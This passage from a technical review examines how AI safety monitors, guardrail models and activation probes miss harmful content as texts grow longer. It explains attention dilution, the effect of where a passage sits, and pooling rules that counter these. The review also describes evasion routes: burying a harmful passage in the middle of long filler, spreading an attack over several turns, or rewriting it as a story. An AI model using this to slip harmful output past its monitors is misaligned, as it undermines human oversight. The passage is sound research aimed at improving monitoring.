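Platforms accept some of these weaknesses because they have so much content to check. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that takes evenly spaced frames from each video, writes a caption and gives one verdict on the whole video. The researchers tested how many of the violating events in human-checked captions also appeared in the model's captions of up to 150 words. The system's captions included 54%, compared with 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for GPT-4.1, two general models that newer ones have since replaced. The system can still catch an event missing from the caption, because the model that gives the verdict also sees the frames.

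UNIVID cost about $180 per million videos, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a simulation, the new system reduced missed violations, weighted by views, from 0.255% under the platform's earlier system to 0.146%, and the rate of wrongful flags from 35.4% to 22.3%. These results don't show how the errors depend on the length of the violation.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, cite an industry disclosure of roughly 112 million removals in six months, 93.8% of them without human review. They also note that a system that reads only a transcript of the sound can miss a violation that is audible in someone's tone or in background noise, or flag alarming words that the scene shows to be harmless.

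### Judging whole threads

Some harm builds up over a discussion, which is a reason to judge the whole thread. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, tried to predict which GitHub discussions would turn toxic, using signs such as shifts in sentiment. On 159 toxic and 207 non-toxic threads, their method reached an F1 of 0.90 with one language model and 0.85 with another. On a separate set of 308 threads, the best F1 was 0.80. Only 21% of those threads were toxic, compared with 43% in the first set, and a smaller share of toxic threads tends to lower precision.

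Researchers could label threads more cheaply with language models, but the labels may be biased in a way that depends on thread size. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares human labels with those of Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, which judged each comment without seeing the comment it replied to. In one large collection of news comments, toxicity rose by 0.15 points per doubling of thread size according to the human labels, but by about 2 points according to the models' labels. In a collection of Wikipedia conversations, it fell by 2.51 points per doubling according to the human labels, but rose by 0.75 according to one model's labels. A monitor trained on such model labels could learn to flag long threads too readily.

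### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran a more controlled test of dilution in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They took sentences from three datasets, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, and mixed harmful and harmless ones at random into numbered lists. They gave a language model each list with a definition of the harm and a short example, and asked it for the numbers of the harmful sentences.

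The models were LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main tests used lists of 600, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, with harmful shares of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. At about 30 tokens per sentence, a 6,000-token list held around 200 sentences, 10 of them harmful at the 5% share. The researchers also varied the position of the harmful sentences and whether the harm was explicit. They ran every setting 128 times with different random selections.

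For comparison, they also gave the models every sentence in the datasets separately:

| Dataset | Share harmful | LLaMA-3: recall / precision | Qwen-2.5: recall / precision | Mistral: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 89% / 48% | 71% / 59% | 90% / 49% |
| Offensive language | 33% | 89% / 43% | 77% / 55% | 84% / 48% |
| Toxic comments | 11% | 98% / 28% | 94% / 47% | 97% / 29% |

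*Results of Ghorbanpour and Fraser for sentences judged one at a time.*

The models missed few harmful sentences but raised many false alarms. LLaMA-3's results on toxic comments imply that it flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser made half of the comments toxic, its precision rose from 28% to 76% because of the higher base rate, while its recall and false-positive rate hardly changed.

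Such false alarms make it hard to judge a long text sentence by sentence. Even Qwen-2.5, the most precise of the three, flagged roughly 13% of harmless comments. If its errors were independent, a harmless text of 20 sentences would have a 93% chance of at least one false flag. Checking each sentence separately also takes many more model calls and ignores the surrounding text.

The models flagged fewer sentences when given a whole list than when given one sentence at a time. Their recall was lower with lists, but their precision was sometimes higher on the shorter ones. When few of the sentences were harmful, LLaMA-3's macro-F1 on hate speech and offensive language was slightly better with lists. When 25% or more were harmful, single sentences gave better results.

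To test dilution directly, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Both recall and precision fell. Precision could fall simply because there were more harmless sentences to flag by mistake, but the fall in recall means the models missed more of the harmful ones.

The paper's abstract says that performance peaks when 25% of the text is harmful. This is true only of macro-F1. In the detailed results, recall and precision for harmful sentences keep rising up to the highest share tested, 50%. Macro-F1 levels off or dips after 25%, especially in longer lists and on toxic comments, because the models flag more freely and recognise harmless sentences less well. An invented example with lists of 100 sentences shows how this can happen:

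| | 25 harmful sentences | 50 harmful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences flagged | 15 | 33 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 10 | 13 |
| Recall | 60% | 66% |
| Precision | 60% | 72% |
| F1 for harmful sentences | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| F1 for harmless sentences | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In these tests, the models missed harm most often when it was rarest, and a moderate share of harm was not the easiest to catch.

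The models were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones. In a list with 20 harmful sentences, for example, a model might flag the correct number but miss 10 of the harmful sentences and flag 10 harmless ones instead. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together gives a model a better idea of how common the harm is, but not enough evidence to pick out each case.

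A monitor might use such a count to choose which documents to check more closely, but it could not rely on the same answer to remove the right sentences. Every list in the main tests contained some harmful content, so the results don't show how often a model would wrongly flag an entirely harmless document.

In lists of 1,500 tokens with a harmful share of 25%, the models also generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. But on two datasets, Mistral did slightly better when they were in the middle third than in the first.

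Explicit harm was easier to find than implicit harm, which contains no slurs or open insults. When Qwen-2.5 judged offensive language one sentence at a time, its recall was 87% for explicit cases and 59% for implicit ones. Much of the harm in a chatbot's answers resembles the implicit kind. For example, dangerous advice about cleaning products can be given without any offensive language.

The harmful share had the same effect on Qwen-2.5 and Mistral in lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. But all three models are small, and far stronger ones have since appeared, so the effect sizes may be out of date. The lists were also unlike real documents, because random sentences have no common subject or story. Ghorbanpour and Fraser think this may have made the task easier, since the models didn't have to follow harm through continuous text. But unrelated social media posts also give a model no context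 for interpreting an ambiguous remark.

The models also had to identify every harmful sentence by number, so some errors may come from losing track of a long list. A monitor that only has to pass or block a text doesn't need those numbers, and researchers have tested guardrail models on that simpler decision with inputs of up to 32,000 words.

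## How much do guardrail models miss as harmless text grows, and why?

Chen and colleagues tested whether guardrail models still recognise a harmful passage when a large amount of harmless text surrounds it. They took short passages already labelled safe or unsafe from 17 public benchmarks, placed each one inside a longer text, and checked whether a guardrail model's verdict still matched the original label.

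The filler came from English Wikipedia. Some articles could trigger a guardrail model by themselves, so the researchers cut the articles into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and discarded any chunk that at least one of a set of guardrail models marked unsafe. The finished texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling in length at each step. Of the 30,400 texts, 17,600 contained a harmful passage, placed at the very start, at the very end, or at one of three points in between. The researchers presented some texts as a user's prompt and others as a model's answer, which the guardrail model received together with the question.

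### How recall falls with length

Chen and colleagues tested 13 guardrail models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of the models can also return a third verdict, "controversial". The researchers scored these two twice, once counting "controversial" as unsafe (strict) and once counting it as safe (loose), which gives 15 rows of results. On average, recall fell by 50 points between the shortest and the longest texts:

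| Guardrail model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False-positive rate, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 19% → 20% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 33% → 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 15% → 5% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 8% → 2% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64% | 47% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 8% → 15% |
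| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% | 16% → 43% |
| Mean of all 15 rows | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% | 13% → 12% |

*Recall by length of text, with selected models from the tests by Chen and colleagues. The means are calculated from their results.*

More than half of the average loss had already happened by 4,096 words, which is not an unusual length for a report or code that a chatbot writes.

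WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on the shortest texts. At 4,096 words, however, WildGuard caught only 14% of the harmful passages, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 81%. An operator can therefore infer very little about how a guardrail model will do on long texts from its score on short ones.

The two most robust models, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard, also flagged many harmless passages, so their good recall on long texts came partly from a general tendency to flag text. Their false-positive rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because some of the harmless passages came from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms.

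The average false-positive rate hardly changed. (According to the paper's text, recall of safe items fell by 1.3 points, but its results table implies that it rose by 1.3.) As the texts grew, the rate rose in some rows but fell in 11 of the 15, so most of the models became more likely to label any text safe. Raising their thresholds for flagging text would have the same effect, which suggests that an operator could recover some recall of harmful text by lowering the threshold for long texts.

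The loose version of Qwen3Guard-Gen caught 56.5% of harmful passages at 256 words, with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, but only 10.3% at 32,768 words. The strict version, which in effect uses a lower threshold, caught 33.5% on the longest texts, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The lower threshold therefore recovered about half of the loss. The rest was a real decline in the model's ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

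Some failures were unreadable verdicts, which WildGuard produced on about 40% of the longest texts and NemotronGuardV3 on 36%. Chen and colleagues scored an unreadable verdict as wrong whatever the text contained, so it counted as a miss on a harmful text and as a false alarm on a harmless one. This scoring is how WildGuard could appear to flag 43% of harmless texts and almost no harmful ones. In live use, the operator would have to decide how to treat unreadable verdicts. Blocking every text that received one would stop some harmful texts, but presumably a similar share of the harmless ones.

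The researchers say that recall falls monotonically, meaning it never rises as the text grows. This is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuardV2 had its lowest recall at 4,096 words and then recovered slightly, while recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose at the last step by 2.8 and 0.3 points. None of the three came close to its recall on short texts.

Some developers have begun to test whether their guardrail models miss harmful content in long text. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail model and a test set of long conversations, incident summaries and reports, up to 32,000 tokens, with harmful content inserted at varying depths. Frontier models of early 2026 also missed more in very long transcripts than in short ones, so the weakness is not limited to small models.

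### Separating dilution from length

Surrounding a harmful passage of fixed size with harmless text makes the whole text longer and the harmful share smaller, and either change could cause the misses. Chen and colleagues separated the two with a control in which they filled the text with copies of the harmful passage, so that it was just as long but entirely harmful. A 64-word passage, for example, would appear 512 times in a text of 32,768 words.

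| | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage surrounded by harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Passage repeated to fill the text | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

*Averages over the 13 models, using the strict version where there are two.*

If the two effects are additive, length accounts for about 18 points of the loss and dilution for the other 33. Dilution also explains why the first row starts lower, because many passages are much shorter than 256 words and even the shortest texts contain some filler.

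The split is approximate, though. Repetition gives a model hundreds of chances to detect the same harm, which may hide some of the effect of length. It could also exaggerate that effect, since a text that repeats one paragraph 500 times is unlike a guardrail model's usual input, and a model may fail on it for that reason.

There is separate evidence that length alone hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems, with padding between the facts and the question. The strictest test masked the padding so that the models could use only the facts and the question, which were still up to 30,000 tokens apart.

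Accuracy still fell under those conditions, even though no dilution is possible. When Llama-3.1-8B had to add up three numbers from a list, its accuracy dropped from 97% to 47%. The smallest drop across the eight combinations of model and task was 7.9 points. Du and colleagues connect this to how models learn about position during training, when they see far fewer examples of related text that is very far apart.

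Their two main models are relevant because developers built several of the guardrail models on them or on close relatives. WildGuard, for instance, is a version of Mistral-7B, which officially accepts about 32,000 tokens. A text of 32,768 words usually has more tokens than that, so WildGuard's near-zero score on the longest texts may come partly from exceeding the limit. The limit can't explain its 14% score at 4,096 words, because those texts fit within it. The losses on problem-solving may differ in size from those in moderation, because solving a problem is a different task from recognising a harmful paragraph.

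Chen and colleagues also sorted their results by the share of the text that was harmful. When the harmful passage made up at least half of an answer, the models caught 83.5% of cases. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 33.6%. For prompts, the figures were 73.7% and 31.7%. The 60 words about cleaning products would fall into the lowest group in a 30,000-word manual. This comparison alone is weak evidence about cause, because the lowest shares occur mostly in the longest texts. But it is consistent with the repetition control and with Ghorbanpour and Fraser's finding that recall falls as harmless sentences are added to a fixed number of harmful ones.

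### Where the passage stands and what surrounds it

Models found the harmful passage more easily at the start or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, average recall was 7 points higher at the two ends than at the three middle positions when the text was 256 words long, and 31 points higher at 16,384 words. For answers, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points.

For answers, recall was highest at every length when the harmful passage came first. When the passage came at the very end, recall was about as low as when it was in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrail models rely mainly on the start of an answer, because a chatbot that goes along with a harmful request usually shows it in the first few lines. If so, they are poorly suited to catching an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful several pages in, like the guide to cleaning an old house.

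The type of filler changed the size of the loss but not its direction. The researchers repeated the test on six of the models with 800 passages and three other fillers:

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 2,048 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Program code | 84% | 66% | 49% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 51% | 39% |

The 800 passages were spread evenly over eight lengths and two labels, so each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages. This makes the differences between fillers uncertain, but all three show a loss of more than 30 points. Code may have hidden the passages least because a paragraph of ordinary language stands out in it.

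Recall was slightly higher, by 2 to 4 points on average, when the filler was on the same subject as the harmful passage than when it was on random subjects. This was less expected, since related filler might seem to hide the passage better. Chen and colleagues explain the result as priming, meaning that related text keeps the risky subject active in the model, so the harmful passage has more effect when it comes.

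A study of a different set-up suggests the opposite. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these documents change a guardrail model's verdict on the same answer. They retrieved five harmless Wikipedia passages for each of 6,795 harmful questions and had eight language models respond. Five guardrail models then judged each response twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its documents.

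On average, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. The researchers labelled 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong. If that sample is typical, the added documents made about 5.4 verdicts in every 100 wrong and corrected about 3.0, a net loss of 2.4 correct verdicts. This is much smaller than the losses Chen and colleagues found in their longest texts, but the added documents were also short.

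The first document accounted for most of the changed verdicts. For the least stable model, one document changed 12.4% of verdicts and eight documents changed 15.5%. The extra documents made even less difference for the other models. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability they found. Random documents also changed fewer verdicts than relevant ones did for four of the five models.

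The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies added text in different places and measured different things. She and colleagues put the documents into the question and left the answer in one piece after them, so it was clear which text the guardrail model had to judge. Chen and colleagues put the harmful passage inside a longer text that the model had to judge as a whole. She and colleagues counted changes of verdict, some of which may be improvements, while Chen and colleagues measured recall, where a fall always means that the model misses more harmful content. A guardrail model can therefore be so sensitive to context that one added document changes its verdict, and also miss a harmful passage more often as the text around it grows.

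### How softmax spreads attention

Guardrail models are language models, and the way such models combine information offers a possible reason for the second problem. A guardrail model reaches its verdict at the last token of its input, which Chen and colleagues call the decision token. To inform the verdict, components called attention heads collect information from all the earlier tokens. Each head gives every token a logit for how relevant it is. A function called softmax then converts the logits into weights that add up to 1. If token *i* has the logit *s*ᵢ, then:

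weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Because the weights must add up to 1, every extra token takes a little weight from the others, even if it is quite irrelevant.

Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens, and a head gives each of them a logit 3 higher than that of any harmless token. Since exp(3) is about 20, each harmful token receives 20 times the weight of a harmless one. With *b* harmless tokens in the text, the passage's share of the attention is:

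100 × exp(3) / (100 × exp(3) + *b*)

| Harmless tokens | Attention on the harmful passage |
|---|---|
| 150 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 32,000 | 6% |

The head still recognises the passage as well as before, and it gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. But there are now so many harmless tokens that their combined weight is greater.

To keep 93% of its attention on the passage among 32,000 harmless tokens, the head would need a logit advantage of 8.4 instead of 3. The advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the amount of harmless text, but the range of a model's logits is limited. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the difference between the highest and lowest logit in each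 head, which averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other. Even if a head used an entire range of 5.7 to separate harmful from harmless tokens, the passage in the example would receive only 48% of the attention among those 32,000 harmless tokens. A few heads had much wider ranges, up to 32.7, and could give the passage far more of their attention.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that the problem is unavoidable for long enough inputs. If all logits lie between a minimum *m* and a maximum *M*, then no token among *n* can have a weight above exp(*M* − *m*) / *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. They show that the logits do stay within fixed bounds in standard models because the vocabulary is finite.

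Such a model must therefore eventually make mistakes. In a text with one harmful token and *n* − 1 copies of a harmless one, the harmful token's weight becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic to register as *n* grows. The model's calculation is then the same as for a text made up entirely of the harmless token, so it must give both texts the same verdict, and one of the verdicts will be wrong.

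In a small experiment, the decline appeared well before that point. The researchers trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and name which of ten categories it belonged to. It learned from sets of at most 16 items and was right 98.6% of the time on sets of that size. Its accuracy fell to 89.7% on sets of 128 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, where guessing would give 10%.

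The proof does not establish the length at which a real guardrail model will start to fail, and a large model can delay that failure. It has many heads in many layers, and Veličković and colleagues note that later layers can partly restore a contrast that earlier ones have blurred. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that diluted attention need not affect the result at all. A head passes on a weighted sum of signals from the tokens. If the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing to that sum, dilution weakens the relevant signal without distorting it, and a later step that rescales the signal can restore it to full strength.

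Whether rescaling helps depends on what the irrelevant tokens contribute, which has to be measured. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this for a different task in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a small language model to pick the one document that answers a question from at most 256 documents, then gave it up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of the output barely changed, so contributions from other documents had replaced the right document's, and rescaling could not have helped.

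Gollapudi and colleagues then changed the attention mechanism. They multiplied the logits by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, the correction implied by the softmax example, and limited how many documents some layers could attend to. On one standard set of questions with 10,000 documents, these changes raised the rate at which the model named the right document first from 0.2% to 20.0%. An improvement this large is strong evidence that diluted attention had caused most of the failure in this model. But finding a document that matches a question is a different task from judging harm, and a million tokens is far longer than the texts that Chen and colleagues used.

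### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for the same process in six of their guardrail models. They measured how much attention the decision token gave to the harmful passage, the filler, and the fixed text of the prompt, averaged over all heads and layers. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, while attention on the filler rose. Attention on the fixed text fell only slightly. When they lengthened the text with copies of the passage instead of filler, attention on the harmful content was higher in the longest texts than in the shortest.

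A fall by a factor of 3 to 5 is modest given that the texts became 128 times longer. The models evidently still give the harmful passage much more weight than the text around it, so dilution affects them much less than it would affect a monitor that weighted every word equally.

On harmful texts, the logit margin (the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe") shrank in all six models as the filler grew. Where it dropped below zero, the verdict flipped from unsafe to safe. In the repetition control, the margin stayed level or rose in most of the models.

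That last result seems at odds with the 18-point loss of recall in the same control. But the loss is an average over 13 models, and this analysis covers only six. It leaves out WildGuard and ShieldGemma, which both caught almost nothing in the longest diluted texts. Length may therefore mostly affect models that the researchers did not examine internally.

Three quantities that all fall as texts grow will be correlated even if they have nothing else to do with each other. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together once the effect of a third, here the length of the text, has been removed. A value of 1 would mean a perfect relationship and 0 none. They had 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths:

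| Relationship | Correlation | After allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the passage and logit margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Logit margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention on the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The correlations remain substantial, as expected if weaker attention shrinks the margin and a smaller margin produces misses. The researchers say the results are consistent with this explanation but don't strictly establish causality, since another factor could be driving all three.

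Differences between models could explain the correlation between attention and margin. The 48 points come from only six models, and a generally better model may both attend more to harmful passages and have larger margins, without one causing the other. Controlling for length does not remove such differences. The strong relationship between margin and verdict also proves less than it seems to, because the sign of the margin is practically the verdict. The argument depends mostly on the correlation between attention and margin, which needs support from experiments that change attention directly.

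### Changing what the model attends to

Chen and colleagues ran two such experiments on the same six models, using harmful texts of 8,192 words and more. In the first, they hid part of the text from the model's attention:

| What the model could attend to | Recall |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| Only an equal amount of random filler | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler restored much of the lost recall. The third row shows that shortening the text was not enough by itself. The 24% in that row is puzzling, since the harmful passage was hidden. Either some trace of the passage got through, or the models flagged those texts for unrelated reasons, in which case some of the correct verdicts in the other rows were also correct by luck.

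This experiment shows that the filler causes misses, but not how. Removing the filler restores attention to the passage, but also removes any other effect the filler might have. For example, a guardrail model could detect the passage and still classify the text as safe because it reads like an encyclopedia article with a harmful quotation in it. Guardrail models are trained on whole texts with a single label each, so it would not be surprising if they judged a text by its general character.

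The second experiment changed only attention. The top 5% of attention heads carried between 28% and 52% of all the attention the passage received. The researchers chose the 5% of heads that most consistently gave more attention per token to the passage than to the filler, whatever the length. In these heads, they multiplied the decision token's attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. In the softmax example with 32,000 harmless tokens, multiplying by 8 would raise the passage's share from 6% to about a third.

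Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively, and it rose in all six models. Applying the same treatment to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by at most 0.3 points. So more attention in these heads leads to more correct verdicts on harmful texts.

However, even the strongest boost recovered less than a third of the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. The researchers changed only one attention head in twenty, and only what the decision token took from those heads, so a larger intervention might have recovered more. It is also possible that much of the loss has other causes, such as how the model classifies the text as a whole. The experiments show that diluted attention is one cause of the misses, but not that it is the main one.

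Safety training mainly strengthened these heads rather than creating them. Chen and colleagues compared each guardrail model with the general language model it was built from, and found that largely the same heads attended to the harmful passage in both. At 32,768 words, the top 5% of heads carried a larger share of the attention on the passage in every guardrail model than in its parent model, by 8 to 20 percentage points.

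These heads also kept giving the harmful passage more attention per token than the rest of the text at every length tested. So when a guardrail model wrongly passes a long text, it has often located the harmful part but given it too little weight. This is why the researchers could design remedies that need no retraining.

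## How can a monitor keep a small harmful part from being averaged away?

A monitor can score a text in pieces and combine the scores with a pooling rule that its designer chooses. The pieces may be single tokens, as in most probes, or passages of a few hundred words. A guardrail model that reads the whole text at once combines the evidence inside its attention heads, where a harmful passage loses weight as the text grows.

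### Five pooling rules

Call the scores of the *n* pieces *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, with higher scores for more suspicious pieces. The mean counts every piece equally:

mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The maximum ignores everything except the most suspicious piece:

maximum = the largest of *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

The maximum of rolling means averages each run of neighbouring scores and takes the highest average. With runs of three scores, it is:

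maximum of rolling means = the largest of (*s*ₜ₋₂ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ) / 3, for *t* from 3 to *n*

The attention-weighted mean gives more weight to the pieces that seem most relevant. The probe learns to calculate a positive weight *a*ᵢ for each piece, usually with the softmax function:

attention-weighted mean = (*a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)

The fifth rule cuts the text into windows, classifies each one separately, and flags the text if any window's score reaches the threshold. This is the maximum rule applied to whole windows.

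Suppose a harmless text has the twelve scores 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1. An innocent spike raises the fifth score to 9, as the word "poison" might in a review of a crime novel. A brief harmful passage raises the fifth, sixth and seventh scores to 7. Weak, scattered evidence raises the first, fourth, seventh and tenth scores from 1 to 3. In the last row of the table, the text with the harmful passage has 1,188 more harmless scores in the same pattern.

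| Text | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means | Attention-weighted mean | Any window flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | No |
| Innocent spike | 1.9 | 9 | 3.7 | 8.6 | No |
| Brief harmful passage | 2.8 | 7 | 7.0 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Weak, scattered evidence | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | No |
| Harmful passage among 1,200 scores | 1.3 | 7 | 7.0 | 2.1 | Yes |

*Calculated with runs and separate windows of three scores. The attention weight doubles with each extra point, and a window is flagged if its mean is at least 4.*

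Among 1,200 scores, the harmful passage has almost no effect on the mean. The attention-weighted mean stays high for longer, but it also falls because of the softmax dilution described earlier. The scores from the two maximum rules don't change.

The plain maximum has the opposite problem, because it ranks the harmless spike above the harmful passage. The rolling mean ranks them correctly because a harmful passage usually raises several neighbouring scores, while a stray word raises only one.

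None of the rules clearly detects the weak evidence in this short series. If a text of 1,200 scores had the same weak evidence throughout, its mean would still be 2.0 but would vary much less by chance. The mean would then be the better rule, as in the earlier comparison of sums and maxima.

### The rules on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested several of these rules on very long texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitored the prompts that Gemini 2.5 Flash received, not its answers, so the results apply to output monitors only by analogy.

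The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. They then tested the probes on long prompts, made by placing a request before or after large amounts of program code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. A 100-token request would make up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

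| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe, maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe, maximum in each of 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
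| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

*Selected results of Kramár and colleagues.*

The attention-weighted probe did almost as well as the rolling probe on short attacks, but it missed 88% of long attacks, while the rolling probe missed 3%. An operator who tested only on short prompts would have seen little sign of this difference.

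The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every long attack. Pooling may not explain all of its errors, because the probe also had a simpler design and the researchers' training settings suited larger probes better. But it caught 86% of the short attacks, so it had clearly learned to recognise them.

The rolling probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, combines two of the rules. It takes an attention-weighted mean within each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest mean as its score. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower that score, however long the prompt is.

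The probe that flagged 82% of harmless long prompts has 20 heads that each score every token, and it adds up the highest score from each head. The researchers had set every probe's threshold on short prompts, which have a few thousand tokens or fewer. A head's highest score is likely to be far greater across 900,000 harmless tokens than across a short prompt.

That threshold explains much of the failure. In another analysis, the researchers gave misses less weight when choosing thresholds, so the probes flagged fewer prompts. The 20-head probe then flagged 23% of harmless long prompts instead of 82%, and still missed only 0.9% of the long attacks. That false alarm rate would still be far too high for a live service. The rolling probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless long prompts and missed 10% of the long attacks.

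The attention-weighted probe handled long prompts well after training on them, so its design was capable of the task. But this training took 22 times the resources, because the internal activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory and had to be moved in and out. The rolling probe did nearly as well without any long training examples.

An automated search also produced rules based on the maximum. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, started from an attention-weighted probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers selected two of them, and both took maxima over the tokens. The search received feedback from some long prompts, which gave it an advantage over the probes developed only on short ones.

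The prompted Gemini models read the whole prompt and gave a verdict. The paper's text claims that one version of the rolling probe beat all of them, but in its main results Flash and Pro had lower overall error, at 2.0% and 2.2%, than that probe (2.5%) or the selected one (2.6%). The error margins are wide. The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about gave a lower error than using either alone.

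After removing long attacks that overlapped with the training data, the researchers had only 436 left, so a difference of one percentage point between two probes is at most about four prompts. Better pooling solved the problem of length, but the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories.

### When the maximum is the wrong rule

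Rules based on the maximum suit harm concentrated in one place. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for high-stakes conversations, in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. The mean and two kinds of weighted mean worked best overall, while the maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close only on a set of medical texts. The researchers suggest that particular words may have determined whether those texts were high-stakes.

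Two other comparisons also favor different methods. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), detectors of false statements in models' answers did better with the maximum than with the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. But reading the last token relies on the model's attention, which dilution weakens in long texts.

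Other designs try to keep the maximum's resistance to dilution without its false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, blame many false alarms on a few technical terms that receive very high scores in harmless scientific conversations. Their probe averages the scores in every run of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages:

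pooled score = (sum of the *K* highest rolling means) / *K*, with *K* = 8

Using the eight highest averages should require more evidence than a single spike, but one extreme token can still supply all eight, because neighbouring runs share 15 of their 16 tokens and the token raises 16 runs at once. The researchers therefore also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations during training. Together, the two changes raised recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The advantage was much smaller on a set of general conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000.

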